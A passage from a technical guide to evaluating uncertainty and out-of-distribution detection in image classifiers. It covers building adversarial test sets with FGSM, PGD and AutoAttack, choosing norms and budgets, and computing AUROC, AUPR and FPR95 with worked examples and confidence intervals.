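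## Building the adversarial set

An evaluator can download an OOD set but has to compute an adversarial set, usually separately for each model. The difficulty of the adversarial set depends on settings the evaluator picks, which can affect the results more than the differences between the models being compared. The choice of settings depends on what a model should do with an attacked image, which researchers disagree about.

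### Reject the image or classify it correctly?

Barker and colleagues want the model to abstain on attacked images, and they measure success by how few it accepts. Abstaining is attractive partly because attacked images are so hard to classify correctly. The main defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, note that even the best models trained this way struggled to exceed 67% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. When a self-driving car's model would misclassify an image, abstaining would often be safer.

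Kopetzki and colleagues argue that a model should classify adversarial images correctly, with human vision as the standard. If a change is too small to alter what an image means, a person would give the same answer with the same confidence, and so should the model. They apply the same reasoning to OOD images, so a slightly altered image of a shoe should still get a high uncertainty score.

If the model should abstain on attacked images, the evaluator reports the AUROC for separating them from clean in-distribution images. If the model should classify them correctly, the evaluator measures its accuracy on them and how far the attack moved each image's score.

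These metrics can conflict. A model that fully met the standard of Kopetzki and colleagues would give every attacked image the same score as its original, so its detection AUROC would be 50%, the same as for random scores. A model with an AUROC of 100% gives every attacked image a higher score than any clean one, including attacked images that it still classifies correctly. Interpreting a detection AUROC near 50% therefore requires the accuracy under attack. Showing that the scores are stable also requires comparing each attacked image with its original, because rises on some images can cancel falls on others in the AUROC.

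Abstaining also has a drawback. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign and then needs a person to set the speed. They tested a model trained with the method that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) introduced in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, which teaches a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, no attack led the model to accept a wrong label for 75.5% of the test images, which is a good result by the usual standard. But for 99.3% of all the test images, the model rejected some version changed by 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the permitted size.

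Chen and colleagues propose a measure that covers both goals. Let ε be the attack budget, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. An image counts as an error if either of these is possible:

- a change of size up to αε makes the model abstain or give a wrong label
- a change of size up to ε makes the model accept a wrong label.

At α = 1, the model may never abstain and must classify every image correctly. At α = 0, it may reject any altered image without penalty. Plotting the error for every α between 0 and 1 shows how small a change must be for the model to handle it without abstaining. For the MNIST model, the share of images without an error falls from 75.5% at α = 0 to at most 0.7% at α = 0.05.

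They also prove, for two classes, when abstaining helps. Take any classifier and make it abstain on all images within a distance δε of its decision boundary. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker must now push an image across the boundary and a further δε beyond it, but a smaller push is enough to cause an abstention. The new classifier's error at α is at most the old classifier's error at a budget of

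max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

With δ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, this is 0.75ε, so abstaining protects at least as well as cutting the attacker's budget by a quarter. At α = 1 it is 1.25ε, and the guarantee is worse than the original classifier's.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) argue in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* that a model should confidently accept an attacked image if it still gets the label right, and should be unsure if it gets the label wrong. This seems the most useful rule for a deployed system, because it penalises both needless abstentions and confident mistakes. It also reveals failures that don't show up in accuracy. One recent form of adversarial training averaged 69.90% accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, against 68.05% for the standard form. Yet it did slightly worse on a measure of how many wrong answers the model accepts across all thresholds (8.00 against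 7.85, where lower is better). Fewer mistakes alone should have improved that figure, so its uncertainty scores must have been worse at identifying the mistakes.

### Which images to attack

The evaluator can attack the ID images, the OOD images or both, and each choice tests something different.

| Attacked images | Compared with | Aim of the attack | What a poor result means |
|---|---|---|---|
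| ID | The same ID images, clean | Change the label | The score does not reveal the attack |
| ID | Clean OOD images | Raise the uncertainty | An attacker can make the model abstain on familiar images |
| OOD | Clean ID images | Lower the uncertainty | An attacker can get unfamiliar images accepted |
| ID and OOD | Each other | Raise it on ID images, lower it on OOD images | The separation fails in the worst case |

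Kopetzki and colleagues ran the first three tests. In the second and third, they attacked only one of the two sets, which shows which set is easier to attack but can also make some scores look better than they should. When the attack alters only the OOD images, a score that is sensitive to the attack's noise can separate the two sets partly by that noise. Attacking both sets removes this advantage.

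For an attack meant to change the predicted label, the evaluator should start from ID images that the model classifies correctly. If the model is already wrong, the attack is unnecessary and may even push the image into the correct class.

### What the attack optimises

A label attack is a perturbation computed to change the predicted class. In its usual form it looks for the altered image x′, within the budget, that maximises the loss

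J(x′, y) = −log p_y(x′),

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the true class y. An uncertainty attack is a perturbation computed to raise or lower the uncertainty score u(x′) itself. It needs no true class, so it works on OOD images as well.

A label attack may produce mistakes that are easy to detect, because its loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose it could reach either of two altered images in a ten-class problem. For the first, the model assigns a probability of 1% to the true class and 11% to each of the other nine. For the second, it assigns 5% to the true class and 95% to one wrong class. The loss is 4.6 for the first and 3.0 for the second, so the attack selects the first. But the model's confidence on that image is only 11%, so almost any threshold would reject it, while the second image would be accepted with a wrong label.

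Stutz and colleagues use an attack that maximises the highest probability the model assigns to any wrong class. This produces confident mistakes, the kind that matter when the model can abstain.

Label attacks can still affect uncertainty as a side effect, and the direction varies. Kopetzki and colleagues found that certainty often stayed about the same, but *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports a worse outcome for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Three kinds of label attack lowered both its accuracy and its entropy on most of 16 datasets, so the model tended to become more confident as it made more mistakes. A good detection result under a label attack may therefore depend on how that attack happens to change that model's uncertainty score.

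Attacks on uncertainty are less common than attacks on predictions. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) observe in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* that most tests of Bayesian models, which average over many possible settings of a network, use only attacks on the prediction. They built attacks that move a chosen quantity, such as the entropy, towards a target value. These attacks raised the entropy on MNIST digits and lowered it on notMNIST letters.

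Their method also deals with a practical difficulty. A Bayesian model's output is an average over random samples, so the attacker can only estimate it. If μ(x′) is the averaged quantity and G is the target, the attack minimises (μ(x′) − G)², whose gradient is

2(μ(x′) − G) ∇μ(x′).

Both factors are averages, and estimating them from the same samples would bias their product, so Arce and colleagues draw separate samples for each. Attacks on Monte Carlo dropout also need careful sampling, because an attack based on a single random pass would follow a noisy gradient.

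### FGSM and projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. FGSM takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

Every pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε, whichever increases the loss according to its gradient. If a pixel value is 0.50 and ε is 0.03, the new value is 0.53 or 0.47. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change of up to ε per pixel would increase it more. In real networks the loss is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image can poorly predict the loss a full step away.

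Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient again at each one.

1. Start at the original image plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move a short distance in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, move the image back to the nearest point within it. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
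5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For an uncertainty attack, the evaluator replaces J with u, or with −u to lower the score.

An attack that stops too early makes a model look more robust than it is, so the usual check is to increase the number of steps and see whether the result changes. Sournac and colleagues ran PGD with 20 and with 100 steps on adversarially trained networks. For the strongest earlier method they tested, accuracy on the attacked images fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that 20 steps were nearly enough for PGD. Switching to AutoAttack, a set of attacks, lowered accuracy by about another four points. A result that no longer changes with more steps can therefore still overstate robustness, so a different attack is worth trying too.

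Some models need a far more thorough attack. Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks for each type of perturbation, with up to 5,000 steps and 50 random restarts, and counted a test image as a failure if any attempt succeeded. Their training makes the model's output nearly flat at the edge of the perturbation budget, which probably gives a short attack little gradient to follow.

Results also depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, assumed an attacker who can see only the model's predictions. They trained a second network to imitate each model, ran PGD on the imitation and tested the original on the resulting images. This is realistic for many systems, but an attacker who has the model's weights can do everything this one can and more, so results from transferred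 images do not show how the model would fare against that stronger attacker.

### Why salt-and-pepper noise is a different kind of test

Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixels to black or white. Barker and colleagues include it among their attacks, alongside FGSM and PGD, but it is better described as a corruption test because it isn't designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. It tests the model on typical damage, such as a faulty sensor might cause, whereas an adversarial test should use the worst change within the budget.

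FGSM can increase the loss far more than random changes of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Suppose the loss is roughly linear and equally sensitive to every value. FGSM moves each value in the direction that increases the loss, so the effects add up. If the changes had random signs, their effects would mostly cancel, and the typical total effect would be smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

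In experiments by Sournac and colleagues, a network with standard adversarial training was 85.1% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 76.1% accurate on images with common corruptions and 51.6% accurate under AutoAttack. They report corruptions separately from attacks, which is clearer. Repeatedly drawing random salt-and-pepper noise until the predicted label changes would be a search for an adversarial example, but a very inefficient one.

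### The norm, the budget and the pixel scale

A norm defines the size of a perturbation. The two common choices are

- **L∞**, the largest change to any single value
- **L2**, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every value slightly, while an L2 budget also allows a large change to a few values. Sournac and colleagues use 8/255 for L∞ and 128/255 for L2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of

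(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74,

which is about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.50. But the L2 budget would let the attacker change a single value by 0.50, or 16 times as much as the L∞ budget allows. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a model can resist one kind of attack and fail against the other.

An attack budget can be interpreted only if the scale of the pixel values is known. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.03 lets each value change by about 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If they run from 0 to 255, the same budget allows a change of only 0.03 of a level, and the attack does almost nothing. Many programs also standardise images by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which is often around 0.25. A budget of 0.03 on these standardised values allows a change of only about 2 levels in the original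 image. The weaker attack would make the model look more robust, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the reported budget alone.

Barker and colleagues, for example, use L2 budgets of 1.0 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the MNIST budget is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 9 levels out of 255. If they run from 0 to 255, it allows a change of only one level in one pixel. They chose the smaller CIFAR-10 budget because small changes are enough to disrupt a classifier of natural images. That is reasonable for building two sets that both disrupt their classifiers, but with different budgets, a lower acceptance rate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST would not show that the CIFAR-10 model was more robust. If both papers use the scale from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 budget is a fifth of the L2 budget in Sournac and colleagues, so the two papers' results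 are not comparable either.

Readers also cannot correct for a different budget, because detection does not change predictably with it. Kopetzki and colleagues expected larger perturbations to be easier to detect, but for one Dirichlet model on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 66.9% at an L2 budget of 0.2 to 32.9% at a budget of 1.0. Random scores would give about 50%, so the model appears to detect attacks moderately well at the smaller budget but is typically more certain about attacked images than clean ones at the larger budget.

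It is best to test several budgets and plot the results. Sournac and colleagues use L∞ budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 over 255, where 0 is the clean test set. Even the largest budget should leave the meaning of the image intact because, as Stutz and colleagues point out, a large enough budget may include ordinary images of other classes, which no model should give the original label.

### What to do with failed attacks

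Some attacks fail, and the evaluator has to decide whether to keep those images. Suppose that a model correctly classifies 1,000 images and that a label attack then changes the label of 600 of them. The other 400 contain a perturbation, but the model still classifies them correctly. Two uncertainty scores, A and B, each flag some of the attacked images:

| | Label changed (600) | Label unchanged (400) | All 1,000 |
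|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by score A | 420 (70%) | 40 (10%) | 460 (46%) |
| Flagged by score B | 240 (40%) | 220 (55%) | 460 (46%) |

Both scores detect 46% of all 1,000 images, but A detects 70% of the 600 successful attacks and B detects 40%. The overall rate does not show that A is much better at catching mistakes, or that B rejects more than half of the images the model still gets right.

AUROC mixes the two groups in the same way. If a score's AUROC against clean images is 90% for the successful attacks and 55% for the failed ones, the AUROC over all of them is

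0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 55% = 76%.

Published papers differ in which images they compare. Kopetzki and colleagues compare all perturbed images with all unperturbed ones. Stutz and colleagues compute AUROC using only successful attacks and clean images that the model classified correctly. The first approach measures how well uncertainty detects altered images, and the second how well it detects alterations that cause mistakes. Someone who wants the model to classify correctly whenever it can should prefer the second, because it does not reward high uncertainty on correct answers.

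Counting only successful attacks makes models hard to compare, though, because each model is then tested on different images. Suppose the model above uses score A, so 180 of its 600 mistakes go undetected. A more robust model makes only 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 images, and its score flags 50 of them. Its detection rate is lower, at 50% against 70%, but only 50 of its mistakes go undetected, compared with 180 for the first model. Reporting the number of undetected mistakes per 1,000 attacked images avoids this problem. Stutz and colleagues report a related figure, the error rate among the images the model does not reject.

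Evaluators should report the attack's success rate, the detection rate for successful attacks and the share of all attacked images that are misclassified and not detected. They should also check whether the attack software returns the original image when an attack fails, because clean copies in the adversarial set pull the AUROC towards 50%.

An uncertainty attack can succeed without changing any label, so the evaluator should keep all the images and measure success by how many cross the abstention threshold.

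### The standard suites and what they leave out

AutoAttack has been a common choice for testing robustness in 2025 and 2026, often alongside PGD. It combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD, and needs little tuning. Sournac and colleagues use it as their main test and PGD as a check. They also name two public benchmarks: RobustBench, which compares models by their accuracy under attack, and AttackBench, which compares attacks.

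OOD benchmarks have mostly lacked an equivalent. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenOOD has no attacked images and that papers that test them use different settings, so their results are hard to compare. They extended OpenOOD with a common set of attacks and tested 16 detectors. Their attacks target the classifier, however, and they distinguish these from attacks meant to fool the detector.

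AutoAttack has the same limitation. It is designed to change the label, and once one of its attacks succeeds on an image, the remaining attacks skip that image without searching for a more confident mistake. It also misses attacks that make the model abstain on correctly classified images, because these leave accuracy unchanged. It has no natural use on OOD images, which have no correct label to change.

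The choice of attack can affect conclusions about robustness. In one experiment in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model appeared robust under standard attacks but performed worse under an attack on its entropy. Sournac and colleagues train their evidential model against perturbations that distort its evidence, but their main test is AutoAttack, which targets the predicted label. The model's uncertainty holds up well there, but this test doesn't measure how it would hold up against an attack on its entropy.

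An evaluator can cover much of what the label attack misses by running PGD on the uncertainty score with the same norm, budget and number of steps. The attack should raise the score on correctly classified ID images and lower it on OOD images and misclassified ID images. This is only a starting point for an adaptive attack, which takes the whole system into account.

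## Computing the separation metrics: AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

The evaluator runs the model on each test set and gets one uncertainty score per image. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviews how researchers summarise such scores, and every paper it covers reports AUROC. Most papers also report AUPR, FPR95 or both. All three metrics take a few lines of code to compute, but AUPR and FPR95 depend on a convention that papers do not always state.

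A small invented example is enough to compute everything by hand. Suppose a model gives these uncertainty scores to five images from each set:

| Set | Uncertainty scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.40, 0.55 |

### The ROC curve and AUROC

A threshold turns the scores into decisions: the detector flags every image that scores above it and accepts the rest. For now, let OOD be the positive class, which means the class the detector is looking for. Two rates then describe what happens at a given threshold:

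- The **true positive rate** is the share of OOD images that the detector flags.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of ID images that it flags.

At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the five OOD images and one of the five ID images, so the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 raises the true positive rate to 100% and leaves the false positive rate unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold.

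AUROC is the area under this curve. Each ID image contributes a strip one fifth wide, whose height is the share of OOD images that score above that ID image. The strip for the ID image at 0.60 has a height of 3/5, and the other four have a height of 1, so the area is

1/5 × (3/5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.92.

Counting pairs of images gives the same AUROC. The OOD image scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The two exceptions are the OOD images that scored 0.35 and 0.50, paired with the ID image that scored 0.60. AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image, with a tie counted as half. Ties can be common with softmax confidence because a computer may round many different values to exactly 1, so the scores are worth storing at high precision.

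Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring all fifteen would leave every AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, AUROC can be used to compare scores on different scales, such as entropy and the u of an evidential model.

### What an AUROC below one half means

For the adversarial pair, the image at 0.02 scores above no ID image, 0.08 scores above one, 0.15 above two, and 0.40 and 0.55 above four each. The adversarial image scores higher in 11 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.44, and the attacked images tend to get lower uncertainty scores than the clean ones. This could easily be chance with five images per set, but with thousands it would be a real effect.

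Reversing the score would raise the AUROC of the adversarial pair from 0.44 to 0.56 but lower that of the OOD pair from 0.92 to 0.08. A deployed system cannot use a different direction for each kind of image, because it has no label showing whether the next image is OOD or attacked.

A coding mistake can also cause a very low AUROC. If the evaluator passes confidence to a function that expects uncertainty, an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. That mistake affects every pair that uses the score, so normal results on the OOD pairs are good evidence that a low adversarial result is real.

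Low AUROC values occur in careful work even without an attack. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of a network's features before scoring, averaged 38.22% on the far-OOD sets for a 200-class version of ImageNet. Attacks can lower AUROC much further. Kopetzki and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to raise their uncertainty and compared them with unaltered house numbers from SVHN. At an L2 budget of 4.0, the AUROC of one Dirichlet model fell from 62.4% to 0.3%, an almost complete reversal of the correct order.

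### Precision, recall and AUPR

Precision is the share of flagged images that are positive. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and AUPR is the area under it.

The usual way to compute AUPR is average precision. Starting from the highest score, the evaluator works down the list and records the precision each time an OOD image appears:

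| OOD image | Images flagged so far | Of which OOD | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 5 | 0.833 |

The mean of the last column is 0.927. Some programs instead join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 0.918 here. This is not quite correct, because precision does not change linearly between two points, as Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) note in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*. The two results are usually very close on large sets, but a paper should state which method it uses.

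The average precision changes when ID is the positive class. The evaluator then ranks the images from lowest score to highest. The first four are ID and the fifth ID image comes seventh, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5/7)/5 = 0.943. Some papers call the two versions AUPR-out (OOD is positive) and AUPR-in (ID is positive).

### FPR95 and the choice of positive class

FPR95, as defined here, is the share of OOD or adversarial images that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of the ID images. The name fits when ID is the positive class, because a false positive is then an OOD or adversarial image that the detector accepts as ID.

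With five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five OOD images and all five adversarial images also pass this threshold, so FPR95 is 40% for the OOD pair and 100% for the adversarial pair.

If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. To catch all five OOD images in the example, it has to flag every image that scores 0.35 or higher, which includes one of the five ID images. FPR95 is therefore now 20%, although the scores are the same.

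| Metric | OOD pair | Adversarial pair |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Average precision, OOD or adversarial positive | 0.927 | 0.533 |
| Average precision, ID positive | 0.943 | 0.514 |
| FPR95, ID positive | 40% | 100% |
| FPR95, OOD or adversarial positive | 20% | 100% |

Both conventions are common. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list papers that use each one, and some that leave the positive class unspecified. They also point out that two well-known sources use the name FPR@95 for different metrics. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so a low FPR95 in their benchmark means few false alarms on ID images. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) computes AUPR with ID as positive, so its AUPR results are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, even on the same pair of datasets.

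AUROC avoids the problem because it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the direction of the score is reversed. For FPR95, the simplest remedy is to write out the definition in words. The "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" that some papers report needs the same care, since it is 100% minus FPR95 under whichever convention the paper follows.

### How AUPR depends on the sizes of the sets

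Suppose a detector flags 80% of OOD images and 20% of ID images at a given threshold. With 1,000 images in each set, it flags 800 OOD images and 200 ID images, for a precision of 80%. With 1,000 OOD images and 10,000 ID images, it flags 800 OOD images and 2,000 ID images, and the precision drops to 29% even though both rates are unchanged and the detector is no worse.

Let p be the positive share, meaning the number of positive images divided by the total for the pair. On large sets, random scores give an AUPR of about p. (On very small sets they do better, because one lucky image at the top of the list counts for a lot. With five images of each class, random orders average 0.61, so the 0.533 of the adversarial pair is actually below chance.)

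AUPR also has a lowest possible value, which is above zero. The worst order puts every negative image ahead of every positive one. To reach a recall of r, the detector must then flag all the negative images as well as a share r of the positive ones, so its precision is

pr / (pr + 1 − p).

Averaging this over all values of r from 0 to 1 gives the floor:

1 + ((1 − p)/p) ln(1 − p).

Boyd and colleagues prove that no set of scores can give a lower value. For average precision on small sets, the minimum is slightly higher, and they give an exact formula for it. With five images of each class, the minimum average precision is 0.354, compared with 0.307 from the formula above.

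The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032, so the convention makes a large difference for this pair:

| Positive class | Positive share | AUPR of random scores | Lowest possible AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID (CIFAR-10) | 27.8% | 0.278 | 0.154 |
| OOD (SVHN) | 72.2% | 0.722 | 0.508 |
| Either, with sets of equal size | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.307 |

An AUPR of 0.70 would be far better than chance if ID were positive and slightly worse than chance if OOD were positive.

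The floor also helps interpret bad results. When Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could reveal label attacks on CIFAR-10, one model's AUPR fell to 31.2% at an L2 budget of 4.0. The clean and attacked sets were the same size, so this was only half a point above the minimum. The model must have given nearly all the attacked images lower uncertainty than nearly all the clean ones.

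Researchers often choose AUPR because it suits problems where one class is rare. Boyd and colleagues explain that even a low false positive rate can then produce so many false alarms that precision is poor, which an ROC curve does not make obvious. That is a good reason to care about precision, but only if the test has a realistic share of OOD images. The 26,032 house numbers reflect how many images the makers of SVHN put in their test set, and a real classifier of animals and vehicles would rarely see one. If 1% of incoming images were OOD, the threshold above, which flags 80% of OOD and 20% of ID images, would have a precision of

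0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 3.9%.

Someone who knows roughly how common OOD images will be can calculate this directly from the two rates, and the result will be more useful than the AUPR of the test sets.

To compare results across pairs, the evaluator can draw random subsets of equal size, which fixes p at 0.5. Boyd and colleagues suggest rescaling instead, by subtracting the floor from the AUPR and dividing by one minus the floor, so that the worst possible result is always 0 and the best is always 1. They claim only that rescaling reduces the effect of the class sizes, and the AUPR of random scores still varies. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, random scores give a rescaled AUPR of about 0.15 if ID is the positive class and 0.44 if OOD is.

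### Using the floor to check a published table

Readers can use the AUPR floor to work out which class was positive when a paper is unclear. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Kopetzki and colleagues label ID images 0 and OOD images 1, which would normally make OOD the positive class. But in their table of uncertainty attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, several AUPRs are 15.4% and none are lower. With the full test sets, the floor would be 15.4% if ID were positive and 50.8% if OOD were positive.

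The AUROCs in the appendix for the same experiments support the second reading. Wherever the AUPR is 15.4%, the AUROC is between 0.1% and 1.6%, so the scores were in almost completely reversed order, which is when AUPR should reach its floor. One of the unattacked results also fits. The model's AUROC is 62.4%, clearly better than chance, and its AUPR is 54.4%, which is above chance if ID is positive (27.8%) but well below it if OOD is positive (72.2%).

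The floor is 15.4% most likely because the code treated ID as positive. Treating OOD as positive could give the same floor if the researchers had used only about 3,800 house numbers, but they don't mention such a subset when describing the data.

This doesn't affect comparisons between models within the table, because they all use the same convention. It does matter when comparing the numbers with another paper's, and it could lead a reader to take an unattacked AUPR of about 80% for little better than chance. Kopetzki and colleagues published a revised version at ICML in 2021, with a new defence based on median smoothing. Its tables would need the same check before anyone quotes them.

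### When the metrics disagree

AUROC averages over all thresholds and FPR95 uses one, so they can rank two methods differently. Take 100 ID images and 100 OOD images, scored by two methods:

- **Method A** gives 90 of the OOD images higher scores than every ID image. It gives the other 10 lower scores than every ID image.
- **Method B** gives all 100 OOD images higher scores than 92 of the ID images. The remaining 8 ID images have the highest scores of all.

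| Metric | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 92% |
| FPR95, ID positive (OOD images accepted) | 10% | 100% |
| FPR95, OOD positive (ID images flagged) | 100% | 8% |

Method B has the higher AUROC, but a threshold that accepts 95 of the ID images must fall among those 8 high scores, so it also accepts every OOD image. Method A would be a much better choice for someone who can reject only 5% of ordinary images. With OOD as the positive class, method B has the better FPR95 by just as wide a margin, because method A cannot detect 95 OOD images without flagging every ID image.

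Real differences are less extreme but still matter. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, which adjusts softmax confidence by rescaling the raw outputs and slightly altering the image, on a CIFAR-10 network. Against SVHN, its AUROC was 89.90%, which many readers would consider good. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 50.92% of the SVHN house-number images, about five times the share that method A accepts at nearly the same AUROC.

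AUROC and AUPR can also rank models differently. On unattacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, Kopetzki and colleagues report an AUROC of 88.0% for the evidential model of Sensoy and colleagues and 87.0% for PostNet, a Dirichlet model that estimates how common an image's features are in the training data. The order reverses for AUPR, with 80.3% for the evidential model and 81.8% for PostNet. If ID was the positive class, AUPR depends heavily on the images with the lowest uncertainty, and PostNet probably had fewer OOD images among them. However, the gaps are small, and the tables do not show the variation between training runs.

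None of these metrics measures how far apart the two groups of scores are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated models that all had a perfect AUROC, including one with a wide gap between the ID and OOD scores and one where the groups almost touched. They argue that the wide gap is safer because a slightly misplaced threshold would do little harm. To compute their proposed metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), they plot the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images accepted against the threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. A lower AUTC is better, and the scores must lie between 0 and 1.

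For such scores, the first area is simply the average ID score, and the second is one minus the average OOD score. AUTC is therefore

(1 − (average OOD score − average ID score)) / 2.

In the fifteen-score example, the two sets of scores average 0.65 and 0.25, and AUTC is 0.30. Squaring every score changes AUTC to 0.32, although the detector could still make exactly the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC depends on such transformations. This dependence makes AUTC a poor way to compare methods whose scores have different scales. A plot of the two sets of scores shows the gap between them just as well.

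### Averaging over pairs

Zhang and colleagues average the AUROCs within each near or far group, giving every OOD set the same weight. Pooling all the OOD images would instead weight each set by its size. For ImageNet, SSB-hard would make up 89% of the pooled near-OOD set, with 49,000 images to NINCO's 5,879. If a score had an AUROC of 70% on SSB-hard and 80% on NINCO, the equal-weight average would be 75% and the pooled AUROC 71%. Equal weights are usually better, since a dataset's size has little to do with its importance.

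The pooled AUROC is exactly the size-weighted average of the separate AUROCs, as long as the ID set is the same. This is also true of FPR95 with ID as positive, because the ID images alone determine the threshold. It is not true of AUPR, or of FPR95 with OOD as positive.

AUPR is the hardest of the three metrics to average, because its chance level and lowest possible value differ from pair to pair. Chen, Gao and Xu average it over six OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Their standard evidential model has an AUPR of 87.13% with CIFAR-100 and 82.32% with SVHN. If they used the full test sets, chance was 50% for CIFAR-100 but only 27.8% for SVHN, so the raw difference exaggerates how much harder SVHN's house numbers are to detect than CIFAR-100's near-OOD objects. Rescaling AUPR as Boyd and colleagues suggest then cuts the difference from 4.8 points to 2.3. Averaging AUROC instead would avoid this problem.

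### Random seeds and confidence intervals

A result can change because of how the training went or because of which images are in the test sets. These need separate checks.

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points produce different scores. Zhang and colleagues train three networks for each method on the smaller benchmarks and report the mean and standard deviation. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC is 88.03% for softmax confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 84.20% for the Mahalanobis distance, with a standard deviation of 2.40. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of it. That is ±0.6 points for softmax confidence and ±6 points for the Mahalanobis distance, so the intervals overlap despite the gap of almost four points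 between the means.

Both methods used the same three networks, so comparing separate intervals wastes information here. It is better to compute the difference between the methods for each network and measure how much that difference varies. A few methods are so unstable that a single run would be meaningless. For example, OpenGAN, which trains an extra network to recognise OOD images, averaged 54.61% on the far-OOD sets with a standard deviation of 15.51.

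For averages over several pairs, the evaluator should first average the pairs within each training run and then compute the standard deviation across runs. In the main CIFAR-10 table of Chen, Gao and Xu, the figure after the ± in the column of averages instead matches the mean of the standard deviations for the six OOD sets, which is 1.41 for their own method. A reader would assume it is the standard deviation of the average. That standard deviation cannot be higher than 1.41 and would be about 0.64 if the results on the six sets varied independently, so the error bars are cautious.

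The evaluator should also generate a new adversarial set for each training run. Repeating PGD on the same network, with a different random start each time, shows how much of the variation comes from the attack.

The effect of the test images can be estimated with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample from the ID scores, with replacement, of the same size as the original set.
2. Do the same for the OOD scores.
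3. Compute the metric on the two samples.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When comparing two methods, the evaluator should use the same sampled images for both and record the difference in each metric. If the adversarial set consists of altered copies of the ID images, each image and its copy should be sampled together. For NINCO, which has only 64 classes, sampling whole classes gives an interval that better reflects how well the result would carry over to other new classes.

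At an AUROC of 90%, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points with 10,000 images in each set, ±1.4 points with 1,000 and ±4.4 points with 100. FPR95 is usually less stable, because its threshold depends on the few ID images with the highest scores. With 100 ID images, moving the threshold past one of them can noticeably change the result.

Many ImageNet results, including those of Zhang and colleagues on the full thousand classes, come from a single downloaded network, so they have no error bars for variation between training runs. Bootstrapping the test images can show whether a small difference depends on the choice of images, but not whether the same method would do better on a newly trained network.

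## Setting a threshold and reporting coverage

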